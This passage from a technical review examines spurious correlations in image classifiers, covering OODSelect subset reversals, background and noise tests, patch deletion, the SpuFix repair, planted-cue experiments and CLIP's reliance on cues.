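The product *Zs*/*S* is each model's accuracy on the selected images. There are too many subsets to try them all, so the method lets each *s<sub>j</sub>* take any value between 0 and 1, adds a penalty when the values do not sum to *S*, and improves the values step by step, as in neural network training.

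A search for such images will nearly always find some for the models used in the search. With three models and thousands of images, for example, the weakest model will do best on some images by chance. Salaudeen and colleagues therefore trained up to 4,200 models per dataset. They used 60% of the models to select the images, 20% to choose between versions of the selection, and the last 20% to measure the correlation they report. In a further check, they kept whole families of networks on one side of the split, for example by selecting images using ResNets and measuring the correlation on transformers. This changed the strength of the correlations but not the conclusions.

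They also compared each subset with a random selection of equal size, to check whether small subsets give negative correlations by themselves. A second comparison, with an equal number of the images that the most models got wrong, tested whether OODSelect merely picks difficult images.

### What the search found

One of the datasets, Terra Incognita, contains photographs of wild animals taken by automatic cameras. The models were trained on images from three locations and tested on a fourth. The correlation between their accuracy at the familiar locations and at the new one was 0.89 over all 6,122 test images, but −0.77 on 1,000 images selected with OODSelect. The examples that Salaudeen and colleagues show suggest a reason. The excluded images include bobcats in the centre of the frame in daylight, while the selected ones include partly hidden bobcats and infrared shots.

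The subset that covered the largest share of its test set came from a chest X-ray task, in which models decided whether an image showed any abnormality. The models were trained on four collections and tested on a fifth, which had 71,433 images. Salaudeen and colleagues report a correlation of 0.86 for the full test set and −0.60 for a subset of 55,000 images (77%). In their more detailed results, which are based on repeated resampling, the correlation for the same subset size is −0.46.

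The next table uses those detailed results. A few extreme models can strongly affect the ordinary (Pearson) correlation, so the table also gives the rank correlation, which uses only the order of the models.

| Test set | All images | Number selected | Selected images | Selected images, rank correlation | Same number of hardest images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.85 | 30,000 | −0.99 | −0.99 | 0.26 |
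| Chest X-rays | 0.85 | 55,000 | −0.46 | −0.32 | 0.84 |
| Online comments (text) | 0.98 | 25,000 | −0.96 | −0.73 | 0.98 |
| Terra Incognita | 0.89 | 1,000 | −0.77 | −0.22 | −0.24 |
| Tumour slides, one hospital | 0.80 | 60,000 | −0.62 | 0.28 | 0.54 |
| VLCS (photographs, five classes) | 0.95 | 800 | −0.33 | −0.43 | −0.23 |
| PACS (sketches, seven classes) | 0.81 | 250 | −0.30 | 0.35 | 0.19 |

Random selections of the same size kept a strongly positive correlation in every row, so small subsets alone do not explain the reversals.

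The evidence is strong for the X-rays and the online comments. On 30,000 X-rays, 42% of the test set, more accurate models did worse almost without exception, and the hardest 30,000 images showed no similar pattern. The evidence is weaker for ordinary photographs. In Terra Incognita, the rank correlation on the 1,000 images has a standard error of 0.18 and is barely distinguishable from zero. The correlation is clearer on 1,500 images, where it is −0.54. In VLCS, the selected images hardly differ from the hardest ones.

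The evidence for a reversal is weakest in PACS. Only 250 of its 3,929 images, about 6%, reach the correlation of −0.3 that Salaudeen and colleagues require, and the rank correlation there is positive. A few extreme models may account for the result. Using rank correlations changes the conclusions for PACS and the tumour slides, although Salaudeen and colleagues say it leaves their conclusions unchanged.

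### How much the subsets prove

Testing on separate models shows that the reversal is not limited to the models used to select the images. It does not show why the reversal happens, because the images are the same. If some other property of these images makes more accurate models do worse, it will affect the new models too.

Wrong labels are one such property. In a task with two answers, a model that correctly classifies 80% of a group of mislabelled images scores 20% on them, and a better model that correctly classifies 90% scores 10%. A search for images on which better models do worse would therefore find mislabelled images. The comparison with the hardest images does not rule this out, because difficult images may outnumber mislabelled ones among them. On the hardest 7,500 X-rays, the correlation was also negative, at −0.44.

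The size of a subset is also easy to misread. In the example with models A and B, suppose B gets every ordinary image right that A does, plus 120 more. Leaving out 81 of those 120 images puts A ahead on the remaining 919, with 700 correct answers to B's 699. The more accurate model then does worse on a subset containing 92% of the test set, although a cue misleads it on at most 200 images. A subset with 77% of the X-rays may likewise contain many images that all models get right, or on which better models still do better. It shows that the rising line depends on the other 23%, but not that a cue misleads models on most X-rays.

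It is also hard to say what the selected images have in common. For the X-rays, Salaudeen and colleagues used patient records and found that a category of pleural conditions, which affect the lining around the lungs, was more common in the subset (68%) than in the full set (61%). The sex and race of the patients differed as well. These differences are modest for such a strong reversal. For the other images, they asked language and vision-language models to describe what set the subset apart. The answers for PACS included "extreme weather conditions", although all its test images are sketches. Salaudeen and colleagues do not consider these descriptions reliable and point out that a model may use patterns that people cannot see or name.

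Vision-language models did not show the reversal when they classified the same images without training on the task. On the selected images, the correlation between their two accuracies was positive for every dataset, from 0.62 for VLCS to 1.00 for the tumour slides. Salaudeen and colleagues warn against taking this as robustness. If the models' training data included the public datasets, both sets of images are familiar to them; otherwise, neither set is familiar in the usual sense.

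The result does help to explain the reversal in the other models. If wrong labels were the main cause, better vision-language models should also have done worse on the selected images. They did better, which suggests that the other models learned something specific to their training images that fails on the selected ones, such as a spurious correlation. This argument is weaker for specialised tasks such as reading X-rays, where a model not trained for the task may do little better than chance.

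Salaudeen and colleagues did not test ImageNet. Their image datasets have between two and ten classes, and the models they trained varied much more in quality than those at the top of the ImageNet leaderboard. Results from ImageNet are mixed. Vasudevan and colleagues counted 170 images that Greedy Soups got wrong and the less accurate ViT-3B got right. A subset on which more accurate models do worse could be built from such images, though many of them may be different for another pair of models. However, more accurate models usually do better on the known cues of Spurious ImageNet. A search for such a subset in ImageNet would also need corrected labels, because otherwise it could select many of the 12% of validation images that Volkov and colleagues judged mislabelled.

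In the published abstract, Salaudeen and colleagues are suitably careful, saying that the rising line "can be" an artefact of combining different kinds of images. Their results support this for at least two of the datasets but do not show how often it happens.

### Is a correlation that helps overall spurious?

Salaudeen and colleagues discuss a rival view, for which they cite Wenzel and colleagues: if a correlation still holds over the shifted data as a whole, it is not spurious. A cue that helps on 800 images and hurts on 200 is, on this view, simply useful evidence that is sometimes wrong. All evidence is sometimes wrong, and a model that gave up the cue would make more mistakes. (Wenzel and colleagues themselves made a narrower claim, that they saw no trade-off between accuracy and robustness.)

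Salaudeen and colleagues reply that a test set can share the biases of the training set. If an occupation is associated with one gender in both, a model that predicts occupation from gender will still do well on average, but its errors will fall on the people who do not fit the pattern. The correlation looks harmless on average because the test set contains few of those people.

Both sides can accept the same numbers, and which side is right depends on how someone will use the model. A user whose images have the same mixture as the test set, and for whom all errors are equally serious, should choose model B. A user who mostly works with night-time photographs, or who needs a reliable answer for each patient, should choose model A. The rival view is weakest when used to defend the claim that models no longer *depend* on spurious correlations, because model B depends on the cue in both cases.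 The mixture of images only determines whether this dependence helps.

### Falling lines without a search for images

In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found that models that do better on familiar (in-distribution, or ID) data sometimes do worse on unfamiliar (out-of-distribution, or OOD) data. They found this on complete test sets, with no selection of images. They argue that earlier studies missed the pattern because of the models those studies compared.

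Their main experiment used Camelyon17 tissue slides. They took ten versions of one network that differed only in the random starting point for training, froze everything except the final layer, and retrained that layer for one to ten passes through the data. They also trained sets of 24 final layers together, with a penalty when two layers responded to the same features. The penalty forced some layers to use features that ordinary training would have ignored.

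Within nearly every version of the network, accuracy on the new hospital fell as accuracy on the familiar hospitals rose. Ordinary training produced only small changes in familiar accuracy, but the more varied final layers covered a wider range and made the pattern obvious. Accuracy on the new hospital often rose with familiar accuracy up to a point and then fell, so the final gains on the familiar hospitals came with losses on the new one.

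Teney and colleagues then kept only the ordinary models trained for ten passes and plotted all versions of the network together. The falling lines disappeared, and the plot showed the vertical line that Wenzel and colleagues had reported, with similar familiar accuracies but widely different shifted accuracies. A study that trains every model for the same time, or keeps only those with the best familiar accuracy, can therefore miss a trade-off.

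The same group found that models more accurate on familiar data did worse on shifted data, to different extents, in four of five other datasets. One was Waterbirds, where the task is to tell waterbirds from land birds and the background, water or land, is a spurious cue. They also proved that, for a simple linear model, using one more spurious feature can reduce the error on familiar data and increase it on shifted data if the relation between the feature and the answer changes enough.

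They say it is hard to estimate how often such cases occur, and they place ImageNet and ImageNetV2 at the mild end, where the two accuracies rise together. Their result mainly concerns the choice between versions of one model. A developer who keeps the version with the highest accuracy on familiar data may discard a more robust one, even if a later model improves on both scores. The fall in mAUC that usually followed fine-tuning on ImageNet-1k may be a related effect.

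Naganuma and colleagues, cited by Teney and colleagues, tried a wider range of training settings and found that the relationship between accuracy on the original and shifted images was more varied than a straight line. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten methods that predict how models will rank on shifted images without using the labels. One method measures how often models agree with one another, and relies on a regularity similar to accuracy on the line. Its predictions had a rank correlation with the true accuracies of 0.996 on ImageNetV2 and 0.973 on ObjectNet.

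Yu and colleagues also applied the methods to three groups of images in which a spurious cue is misleading. The agreement method had a correlation of 0.473 for waterbirds on land, 0.162 for blond men in a dataset where most blond people are women, and −0.530 for ill women in a set of chest X-rays. The other methods mostly failed too. Five of the methods had average correlations between 0.64 and 0.79 on single classes of PACS, which are also narrow groups but lack a strong cue, so narrowness does not explain the failure. Each of the three groups had only 30 models and at most 661 images. The methods also did not use labels, so the study does not directly measure whether familiar accuracy and worst-group accuracy rise together. It shows that methods that work well on the usual ImageNet variants can give poor guidance for a group defined by a cue.

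### Gaps between regions of the world

A group of images can also fall behind others even when more accurate models don't do worse on it. In *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?*, Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues (2023) tested 98 models on photographs of household objects from around the world. The photographs came from two datasets, DollarStreet and GeoDE, whose objects they matched to ImageNet classes.

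Accuracy on DollarStreet rose linearly with ImageNet accuracy (R² = 0.93), but by only about half a point for each additional point on ImageNet, compared with 1.2 points on ImageNetV2. It rose almost twice as fast on photographs from Europe as on those from Africa, and the gap between the two regions more than tripled from the weakest models to the best.

This widening is partly arithmetic, because a model that recognises very little in either region cannot have a large gap between them. If accuracy rose from 10% to 40% in Europe and from 5% to 20% in Africa, the gap would grow from 5 to 20 points even though accuracy had quadrupled in both regions. The average gap changed much less among stronger models, from 14.5 points for the ResNets to 17.0 points for the best CLIP model. On GeoDE, progress on ImageNet did not predict any change in the gap, which was 5.0 points for the ResNets and 6.5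 points for that CLIP model. These results are therefore better evidence that gaps persist than that they grow.

Richards and colleagues did not identify any cues, so the gap may have several causes. A model may rely on the kind of kitchen in which a stove usually appears in its training photographs, or it may never have seen that kind of stove. One experiment suggests that much of the gap comes from the final layer. When they retrained only this layer of an ImageNet-trained transformer on DollarStreet images, the gap fell from 17.1 to 5.5 points on DollarStreet, and from 4.9 to 1.6 points on GeoDE, which was not used in the retraining. The network could already detect features that work in both regions, but its original final layer weighted them poorly. This would happen if the weights favoured either spurious cues or the object designs most common in ImageNet.

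## Experiments that alter the image or the model

Most of the evidence so far comes from comparing different photographs or different models, which can differ in more than the cue. Otters on land, for example, may also be in unusual positions. In an experiment, researchers change only the cue. If they replace the feeder in a hummingbird photograph with leaves and the "hummingbird" probability falls, the bird can't explain the drop, because it is the same in both pictures. Researchers can also remove the part of a model that responds to feeders, or train a model on images with a cue they added.

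Edits can have side effects, however. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) tested a method that edits a suspected cue, such as the background, and checks whether the model's scores change more than they do after simple pixel changes. The method also flagged 10 of 30 placebo edits, which performed the same operation but kept the cue, for instance by replacing one water scene with another. It flagged none of them once placebo edits became the baseline. A drop in accuracy after an edit is therefore weak evidence that the model depends on the cue, unless a similar edit that keeps the cue has a smaller effect.

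### Noise on the object or its surroundings

Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022), in *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, added random noise to either the object or its surroundings and measured the accuracy of 42 models. To locate the object, they used maps of where an adversarially robust network responds to certain features, and enlarged these areas slightly. Paid workers had judged these features to be part of the object.

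A model that resists noise in general will lose little accuracy in either case. To allow for this, the researchers defined *relative core sensitivity* (RCS). If *a*<sub>s</sub> is the accuracy with noise on the surroundings, *a*<sub>o</sub> the accuracy with noise on the object, and *ā* the average of the two, then

$$\text{RCS} = \frac{a_s - a_o}{2\min(\bar a,\ 1-\bar a)}$$

The denominator is the largest possible difference for that average, so a model that depends only on the object can reach 1. The table shows five of the 42 models.

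| Model | Unaltered | Noise on surroundings | Noise on object | RCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 92.2% | 84.5% | 57.6% | 0.46 |
| DeiT-B | 95.8% | 94.6% | 91.6% | 0.22 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 87.2% | 91.2% | 82.3% | 0.33 |
| Inception-V4 | 87.6% | 81.9% | 67.7% | 0.28 |
| ViT-T | 61.1% | 36.8% | 11.7% | 0.52 |

EfficientNet-B4 and Inception-V4 have nearly the same accuracy on unaltered photographs, but their accuracies differ by 9.2 points when the object's surroundings are noisy. The noise raised EfficientNet-B4's accuracy, perhaps because some of the original surroundings were associated with the wrong class.

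More accurate models depend less on the surroundings when dependence is measured by the accuracy lost to noisy surroundings, but not when it is measured by RCS. Across the 42 models, accuracy on unaltered photographs has a correlation of −0.67 with that loss (calculated for this reference) and 0.01 with RCS. ViT-T lost more accuracy from noisy surroundings than any other model, yet it has one of the highest RCS values because noise on the object reduced its accuracy even more.

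It is doubtful that transformers are more sensitive to spurious features than convolutional networks, although Singla and colleagues conclude this from an average RCS of 0.23 for transformers and 0.41 for convolutional networks. The transformer DeiT-B lost 1.1 points when the surroundings were noisy, while ResNet50 lost 7.8. DeiT-B has a low RCS because it also lost little when the noise was on the object, which it may still have recognised through the noise. Transformers also do no worse than convolutional networks on mAUC or object focus.

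Neuhaus and colleagues criticize the test because masking only the object leaves its outline visible, while masking a whole box around it hides an unrealistic amount of the picture. The accuracies in the table also differ from ordinary validation accuracies, because most of the models had probably trained on the test photographs. The test images and the images that Singla and colleagues set aside for training add up to 1,281,167, the size of the ImageNet training set.

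The researchers then trained a ResNet-50 with the same noise on the surroundings in about half of the batches, and added a penalty whenever small changes to the surroundings affected the error. Compared with ordinary training, this raised accuracy with noisy surroundings from 52.0% to 63.9%, while accuracy on unaltered images hardly changed, from 74.4% to 75.0%. Some of this gain probably comes from practice with the type of noise used in the test. But greater resistance to noise in general would also have raised accuracy with noise on the object, which instead fell from 12.1% to 9.0%. The new model therefore seems to depend less on the surroundings, although we could not tell this from its accuracy on unaltered images.

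### Swapped backgrounds and smaller objects

Replacing the background gives a more natural picture than adding noise. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues made the ImageNet-9 dataset by combining objects and backgrounds from different ImageNet photographs. According to the summary in *Corner Cases*, they concluded that more accurate models rely less on backgrounds. Hesse and colleagues also swapped backgrounds, and their object-focus results are consistent with this conclusion.

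*Corner Cases* also varies the object's size and position. In ImageNet, the object is usually near the centre and takes up about half the picture on average. The researchers cut out each object along its bounding box, the rectangle annotators had drawn around it, and filled the hole with generated background. They then shrank the object and pasted it into the centre or the top right corner, either on its own background or on one from another class.

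The table gives the results for five models. A large object fills a quarter of the picture, and a small one fills a sixteenth.

| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Large, centre, own background | Large, centre, other background | Small, corner, other background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 80.2% | 72.4% | 55.9% | 6.8% |
| CoAtNet | 83.6% | 72.7% | 45.5% | 3.3% |
| MViTv2 | 83.8% | 70.5% | 48.0% | 1.4% |
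| Hiera | 84.5% | 74.1% | 47.3% | 1.3% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 85.9% | 79.8% | 67.4% | 15.0% |

The third and fourth columns differ only in the background, so they provide the best test of reliance on it. ConvNeXt-B, the most accurate model, lost 12 points and ResNet-50, the least accurate, lost 17. The three models with accuracy between theirs each lost 23 to 27 points. ConvNeXt-B is also the only one of the five trained on the larger ImageNet-21k, so its smaller drop may come from the data. Five models are too few to establish a trend, but the three middle models clearly depended more on the background than ResNet-50 did, despite being more accurate.

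A comparison between two versions of ResNet-50 comes closer to a controlled experiment. One was trained in the ordinary way and the other with heavy *data augmentation*, which randomly alters the training images by changing colours, erasing areas or mixing two pictures. Augmentation raised ImageNet accuracy from 76.1% to 80.3%, and accuracy on small objects in the centre of their own background from 38.6% to 49.1%. But accuracy on large objects in the corner of another background fell from 46.6% to 36.4%, and it also fell for smaller objects placed the same way.

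This fall may be partly an artifact of the test. One of the augmentation methods, CutMix, pastes a rectangle from one photograph into another and divides the label between the two classes by area. A model trained this way learns to assign only a quarter of the label to a pasted rectangle that fills a quarter of the picture, whereas the test requires it to name the pasted object and ignore the rest. CutMix cannot fully explain the fall, because accuracy rose on small objects in the centre of another background.

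Accuracy also depends on how the objects are cut out. When the researchers cut along the object's outline instead of its bounding box, ResNet-50's accuracy on large, centred objects placed on another background dropped from 55.9% to 31.3%. They attribute this to poor outlines for small and thin objects. Another likely reason is that a bounding box includes some of the object's original surroundings. If so, the main test understates how much the models depend on context.

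The choice of backgrounds can favour some models over others. In a harder version of the test, the researchers pasted dogs and a box turtle onto backgrounds from classes such as "snorkel" and "gondola", which ConvNeXt-B had often named correctly when the object was missing. With a large object in the corner, ConvNeXt-B's accuracy was 17.0%, compared with 28.6% for ResNet-50. ConvNeXt-B may have done worse because the researchers chose the backgrounds based on its weaknesses.

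### Removing one patch at a time

Because a vision transformer processes a picture as a list of patches, researchers can delete a patch without putting anything in its place. This avoids unnatural pixels such as noise or grey squares, which can change a prediction by themselves. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* uses this property. The model divides each picture into 196 patches, and the researchers deleted them one at a time. The influence of patch *k* is the resulting fall in the probability of the correct class:

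$$\Delta_k = p(x) - p(x \text{ without patch } k)$$

Two scores then compare the influence of patches outside the object's bounding box with that of patches inside it. One divides the average influence outside by the average inside, and the other divides the highest influence outside by the highest inside. A value above 1 means that the surroundings had more influence than the object.

The three models they tested have the same architecture but different training. One was trained with labels, and the other two, DINO and MAE, were trained on images without labels before fine-tuning. On 26,317 photographs that all three classified correctly, the ratio of averages was 0.54 for the model trained with labels, 0.33 for DINO and 0.61 for MAE. All three therefore relied more on the object than on its surroundings, but to quite different degrees. The researchers note that MAE had the highest ratio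 despite its strong predictive performance, consistent with earlier findings that high accuracy does not guarantee reliance on meaningful features.

The ratio of highest values was above 3 for "puck" in all three models. This agrees with the poor results for "puck" on cue-only images, though that test uses photographs without the object and this one removes parts of photographs that have the class label. The method also identified photographs in which a watermark had more influence than the object.

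However, the ratio of highest values is biased by object size. If an object covers 10 patches, the highest value inside comes from 10 numbers and the highest value outside from 186, so the outside value will tend to be larger even if all patches matter equally. This may be why, for the model trained with labels, the ratio of highest values fell from 0.88 for the smallest objects to 0.51 for the largest, while the ratio of averages rose from 0.37 to 0.64.

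Deleting single patches can also miss a cue that covers a large area. If a model can recognise a rink from any of 100 patches of ice, deleting one patch will hardly change its answer, even though the model would fail if all the ice were deleted. A low score is therefore weaker evidence that a model doesn't depend on a cue than a high score is that it does.

### SpuFix: removing a known cue from the class score

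Another approach leaves the photographs unchanged and alters the model. As described earlier, neural PCA splits the logit of a class into separate contributions α<sub>*l*</sub> plus a constant. Neuhaus and colleagues had already marked some of these components as spurious. Their repair method, SpuFix, keeps such a contribution when it is negative and sets it to zero when it is positive. This is the same as subtracting its positive part from the logit:

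$$f_k^{\text{SpuFix}}(x) = f_k(x) - \sum_{l \in S_k} \max\{\alpha_l^{(k)}(x),\, 0\}$$

Here *S<sub>k</sub>* is the set of spurious components for class *k*. The method needs no retraining and no new labels.

The earlier example with one bird component and one feeder component shows the effect. The average "hummingbird" photograph had a bird product of 3 and a feeder product of 1. The constant of the final layer is *b*.

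| Photograph | Bird component | Feeder component | Logit before | Logit after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird at a prominent feeder | 0 | +4 | 8 + *b* | 4 + *b* |
| Bird without a feeder | 0 | −1 | 3 + *b* | 3 + *b* |
| Feeder without a bird | −3 | +4 | 5 + *b* | 1 + *b* |

Before the repair, the empty feeder scores higher than the bird without a feeder. Afterwards, both birds score higher than the empty feeder. But the bird without a feeder still loses one point for the missing feeder, because SpuFix keeps negative contributions. The method therefore targets classes predicted from the cue alone, and does less for objects a model misses when their usual cue is absent.

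Other networks have different internal features, so Neuhaus and colleagues need a way to find the same cue in them. For each spurious component, they look for the direction in the new network's products that varies most closely with α<sub>*l*</sub> across the training images of the class:

$$b_l \propto \sum_{s}\big(\tilde\psi_k(x_s) - \bar{\tilde\psi}_k\big)\,\alpha_l^{(k)}(x_s)$$

The sum runs over these training images, ψ̃<sub>*k*</sub> stands for the second network's products, and the bar marks their average. If feeders raise α<sub>*l*</sub> in the first network, this direction captures whatever else changes in the second network when a feeder appears. The researchers then remove the positive contributions along the matched directions.

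| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | mAUC before | mAUC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet50 | 57.4% | 56.8% | 0.630 | 0.763 |
| ResNet101 | 82.8% | 82.8% | 0.748 | 0.795 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 84.8% | 84.8% | 0.803 | 0.819 |
| VOLO-D5 | 87.1% | 87.1% | 0.882 | 0.907 |
| EVA-G | 89.8% | 89.8% | 0.919 | 0.925 |

The robust ResNet50, in which the researchers had found the cues, improved most. Its AUC rose in 95 of the 100 classes, including "flagpole" (from 0.279 to 0.819) and "bookshop" (from 0.332 to 0.932). The other models may have improved less because they depend less on these cues or because the matched directions capture the cues only in part.

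The two versions of VOLO-D5 share the same architecture, training images and resolution, and both have an accuracy of 87.1%, but one has an mAUC of 0.882 and the other 0.907. Among models trained only on ImageNet-1k, an mAUC gain this large normally comes with more than two extra points of accuracy. Two models with equal accuracy can therefore differ in how much they rely on known cues. Earlier comparisons between models also suggested this, but those models differed in other ways too.

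Using mAUC to judge SpuFix is somewhat circular, because Neuhaus and colleagues selected the Spurious ImageNet photographs for high values of α, the quantity that SpuFix reduces. They therefore also tested SpuFix on the 30 photographs that they had collected without using any model.

| Cue-only photographs (10 each) | Wrong class predictions, before → after | Average probability of that class, before → after |
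|---|---|---|
| Feeders ("hummingbird") | 6 → 3 | 0.57 → 0.13 |
| Buildings or canals ("gondola") | 8 → 4 | 0.61 → 0.13 |
| US flags ("flagpole") | 7 → 0 | 0.70 → 0.05 |

The total fell from 21 to 7, so the benefit does not depend on the selection by α. But the researchers ran this check only on the robust ResNet50, so it does not show how well the repair works in VOLO-D5 on photographs collected this way. In any model, SpuFix can remove only cues that someone has already found.

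### Switching off a feature inside the network

SpuFix works on the last step of a classifier, whereas *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* intervenes at an earlier layer of a vision transformer. The researchers trained *sparse autoencoders*, which represent a network's internal activity at any moment using a few features from a large set. They then traced which features contribute most to a prediction. For one photograph of a freight car, the features that contributed most to the "freight car" feature responded to graffiti, containers and wheels.

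For each of seven classes known to have a spurious cue, the researchers used a single photograph to identify the feature for that cue, then switched the feature off. ImageNet accuracy went from 84.9% to 84.8%, while mAUC rose from 0.854 to 0.904. SpuFix, which uses all the training images of a class to locate the cue, reached 0.917 with the same accuracy. These mAUC averages appear to cover only the seven classes, so they are not comparable with mAUC over all 100. The two editing methods are quite different, but both made the model much better at separating objects from cues and barely changed its accuracy.

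Switching off part of a network can also damage it in ways unrelated to the cue, so a comparison with random features is useful. Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, made this comparison on 50 ImageNet classes with a related method. When they replaced the ten most important features for a class with their average values, a vision transformer's accuracy fell from 70% to 44%, but it fell only to 66% when they replaced randomly chosen features. This supports the assumption that such methods find features the model uses, although the experiment did not target spurious cues.

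### Planting cues in the training data

With natural photographs, researchers first have to discover which cues a model has learned. Alavi avoided this problem by adding two cues to the training images. The task was to tell waterbirds from land birds, as in the Waterbirds dataset. Alavi pasted cut-out birds onto land or water scenes so that the background matched the type of bird 95% of the time. Alavi also added a semi-transparent watermark, similar to the one in the 2023 dataset ImageNet-W, that matched the type of bird 90% of the time, then trained a ResNet-50 pre-trained on ImageNet on these images.

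The model was 98.9% accurate on new images with the same mixture of cues. Its accuracy was 66.5% in its worst group, where both the background and the watermark pointed to the wrong type of bird. If the two cues vary independently, this group makes up 0.5% of the images (5% × 10%), so its errors lower overall accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points.

A simplified model in the paper explains why a well-trained classifier behaves this way. In this model, the classifier assigns a weight of log(ρ/(1 − ρ)) to a cue that agrees with the label with probability ρ. The weight is 2.9 for the background and 2.2 for the watermark. The bird itself would have a weight of 4.6 if it identified the class with 99% reliability. The classifier adds the weights of the cues that point to the correct class, subtracts the others, and answers correctly if the total is positive.

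| Background | Watermark | Total with both cues | Total without the background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | Helpful | 9.7 | 6.8 |
| Helpful | Misleading | 5.3 | 2.4 |
| Misleading | Helpful | 3.8 | 6.8 |
| Misleading | Misleading | −0.5 | 2.4 |

The classifier is wrong only when both cues mislead it. If training removes its dependence on the background, it classifies every group correctly. But the total for images with a helpful background and a misleading watermark falls from 5.3 to 2.4, because the background no longer offsets the watermark.

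The real network changed in the same way when Alavi retrained it on images with random backgrounds. Its worst-group accuracy rose from 66.5% to 93.4%, but its accuracy on images where only the watermark was misleading fell from 97.3% to 93.5%. Reducing a model's reliance on one cue can therefore increase errors due to another, and a test of only the first cue would miss them. Li, Evtimov and colleagues had documented such trade-offs in 2023 and named them the Whac-a-Mole effect. When Alavi randomised both the background and the watermark, worst-group accuracy reached 98.2%.

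Such repairs also depend on accurate edits. Alavi randomised the backgrounds and, in 5% of the training images, also deliberately replaced the bird with one of the other type without changing the label. These replacements lowered worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%, slightly below its level without any repair. Edits made by generative models rarely damaged the bird, but only 14% to 43% of the accepted edits actually changed a land background to water or the reverse.

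Alavi found an even larger gap after training a network from scratch to tell cats from dogs in small pictures with four planted cues, each matching the label 95% of the time. Ordinary accuracy was 99.2% and worst-group accuracy was 0.0%. Randomising all four cues during training raised worst-group accuracy to 70.9%. The network could reach only about 73% accuracy from the animals alone, so in this case most of the other 26 points of ordinary accuracy came from the cues.

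Planted cues differ from natural ones. In the bird experiment, every picture has a background associated with one of only two answers, and the background correlates closely with the label. In ImageNet, most hummingbird photographs have no prominent feeder, and the absence of one gives little information about which of the other 999 classes is correct. A planted watermark is also easy to separate from the bird, while a flag usually hangs from the flagpole that the model is supposed to recognise. Researchers can therefore measure a model's dependence on planted cues exactly, but the 32-point gap between ordinary and worst-group accuracy does not estimate the gap for models trained on natural photographs.

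## Vision-language models and encoders trained on web data

Many current vision systems learn from web photographs and their captions instead of ImageNet's labels, and people use them to answer questions as well as to name objects. These models may never have learned the ImageNet link between feeders and the label "hummingbird", but web data has its own regularities.

### How CLIP and chat models reach an answer

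CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, each of which turns its input into a list of numbers. Training adjusts both networks so that the lists for an image and its caption point in similar directions. The score for an image list *x* and a text list *t* is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$y(x,t) = \frac{x \cdot t}{\|x\|\,\|t\|}$$

To classify a photograph, the user writes a text for each class, such as "an image of a hummingbird", and picks the text with the highest score. This is called *zero-shot* classification because it needs no labelled examples of the classes.

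A spurious cue can still raise the score. Suppose each list has only two numbers, one for birds and one for feeders. Photographs with captions about hummingbirds often show feeders, so the text "hummingbird" has the list (0.8, 0.6).

| Photograph | Image list | Score for "hummingbird" |
|---|---|---|
| Bird at a feeder | (1, 1) | 0.99 |
| Bird without a feeder | (1, 0) | 0.80 |
| Feeder without a bird | (0, 1) | 0.60 |

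The empty feeder gets the label "hummingbird" if no other text scores above 0.60. But the user can add the text "bird feeder" without retraining the model, and that text would score close to 1.

A multimodal language model, such as a chat model that accepts images, also starts with an image encoder. The encoder divides the image into patches and turns them into lists of numbers, which the language model processes together with the question. A cue can therefore mislead either the encoder or the language model, which has also learned from text that goalies and pucks often appear together.

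### ImageNet's cues in CLIP

Dreyer and colleagues tested CLIP on 50 of the spurious cues from Spurious ImageNet. They compared two ways of classifying images with the same image encoder: matching images with class names, and fitting a linear classifier to the encoder's output for ImageNet photographs. Matching with class names was more robust to the cues. Because the encoder was the same, the linear classifier's extra dependence on the cues must come from the step after the encoder.

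In *Spuriosity Rankings*, Moayeri, Wang and colleagues found a similar effect. They measured how far each model's accuracy on low-spuriosity images exceeded what its accuracy on high-spuriosity images would predict. This excess dropped significantly when they fitted a final layer to ImageNet on top of a fixed CLIP encoder. The mAUC scores of CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet may therefore understate how robust CLIP is to these cues when used with text.

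However, the comparison favours CLIP because the 50 cues come from a network trained on ImageNet, and the linear classifiers also learned from ImageNet photographs.

Dreyer and colleagues therefore also searched for failures in CLIP itself. They used a sparse autoencoder to split CLIP's image embedding into components and estimated how much each one contributed to the score for a class name. They flagged a component if its contribution to high-scoring images from other classes was more than three standard deviations above its average contribution to images of the class itself. They then inspected the flagged components by hand.

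They also tested whether fuller class descriptions and phrases such as "an image of" helped. The last column shows the change in spurious AUC, with its standard error.

| Type of failure | Cases found | Change with fuller text |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous word, such as "crane" (bird or machine) | 76 | +0.151 ± 0.028 |
| Compound noun, such as "Egyptian cat" | 78 | +0.055 ± 0.021 |
| Writing in the image | 21 | +0.117 ± 0.033 |
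| Spurious correlation | 57 | −0.005 ± 0.012 |

CLIP did significantly worse than the linear classifiers on ambiguous names and on writing in images. Ambiguous names are a different problem from spurious features, because "crane" is a correct name for a construction crane, and a clearer description largely helps. Better wording made no difference for spurious correlations, so these probably come from what the model has learned about the images rather than from unclear wording.

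A classifier built on CLIP features can pick up a new cue. Dreyer and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the output of a CLIP model for skin photographs to distinguish melanomas from other lesions. The classifier used a red hue as evidence against melanoma. When they made the test photographs redder, accuracy on melanomas fell from 80.5% to 59.9%, while accuracy on other lesions rose from 68.1% to 82.8%. The average of the two fell by only three points, although the classifier missed twice as many melanomas.

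They then retrained the classifier with random changes along the "red" direction in CLIP's output, and the loss on melanomas shrank from 20.6 to 5.1 points. Reddening a photograph also changes the lesion's colour, which can be legitimate evidence, so the 20.6-point loss may not come entirely from the background.

### The dispute over CounterAnimals

*A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (2024) introduced CounterAnimals, a dataset made to test CLIP's dependence on backgrounds. According to *SwordBench* (2026), its photographs of 45 kinds of animal came from iNaturalist, an app for recording wildlife, and poor or ambiguous ones were removed by hand. The "common" part shows animals in their typical habitat, and the "uncommon" part shows them elsewhere, such as polar bears on grass.

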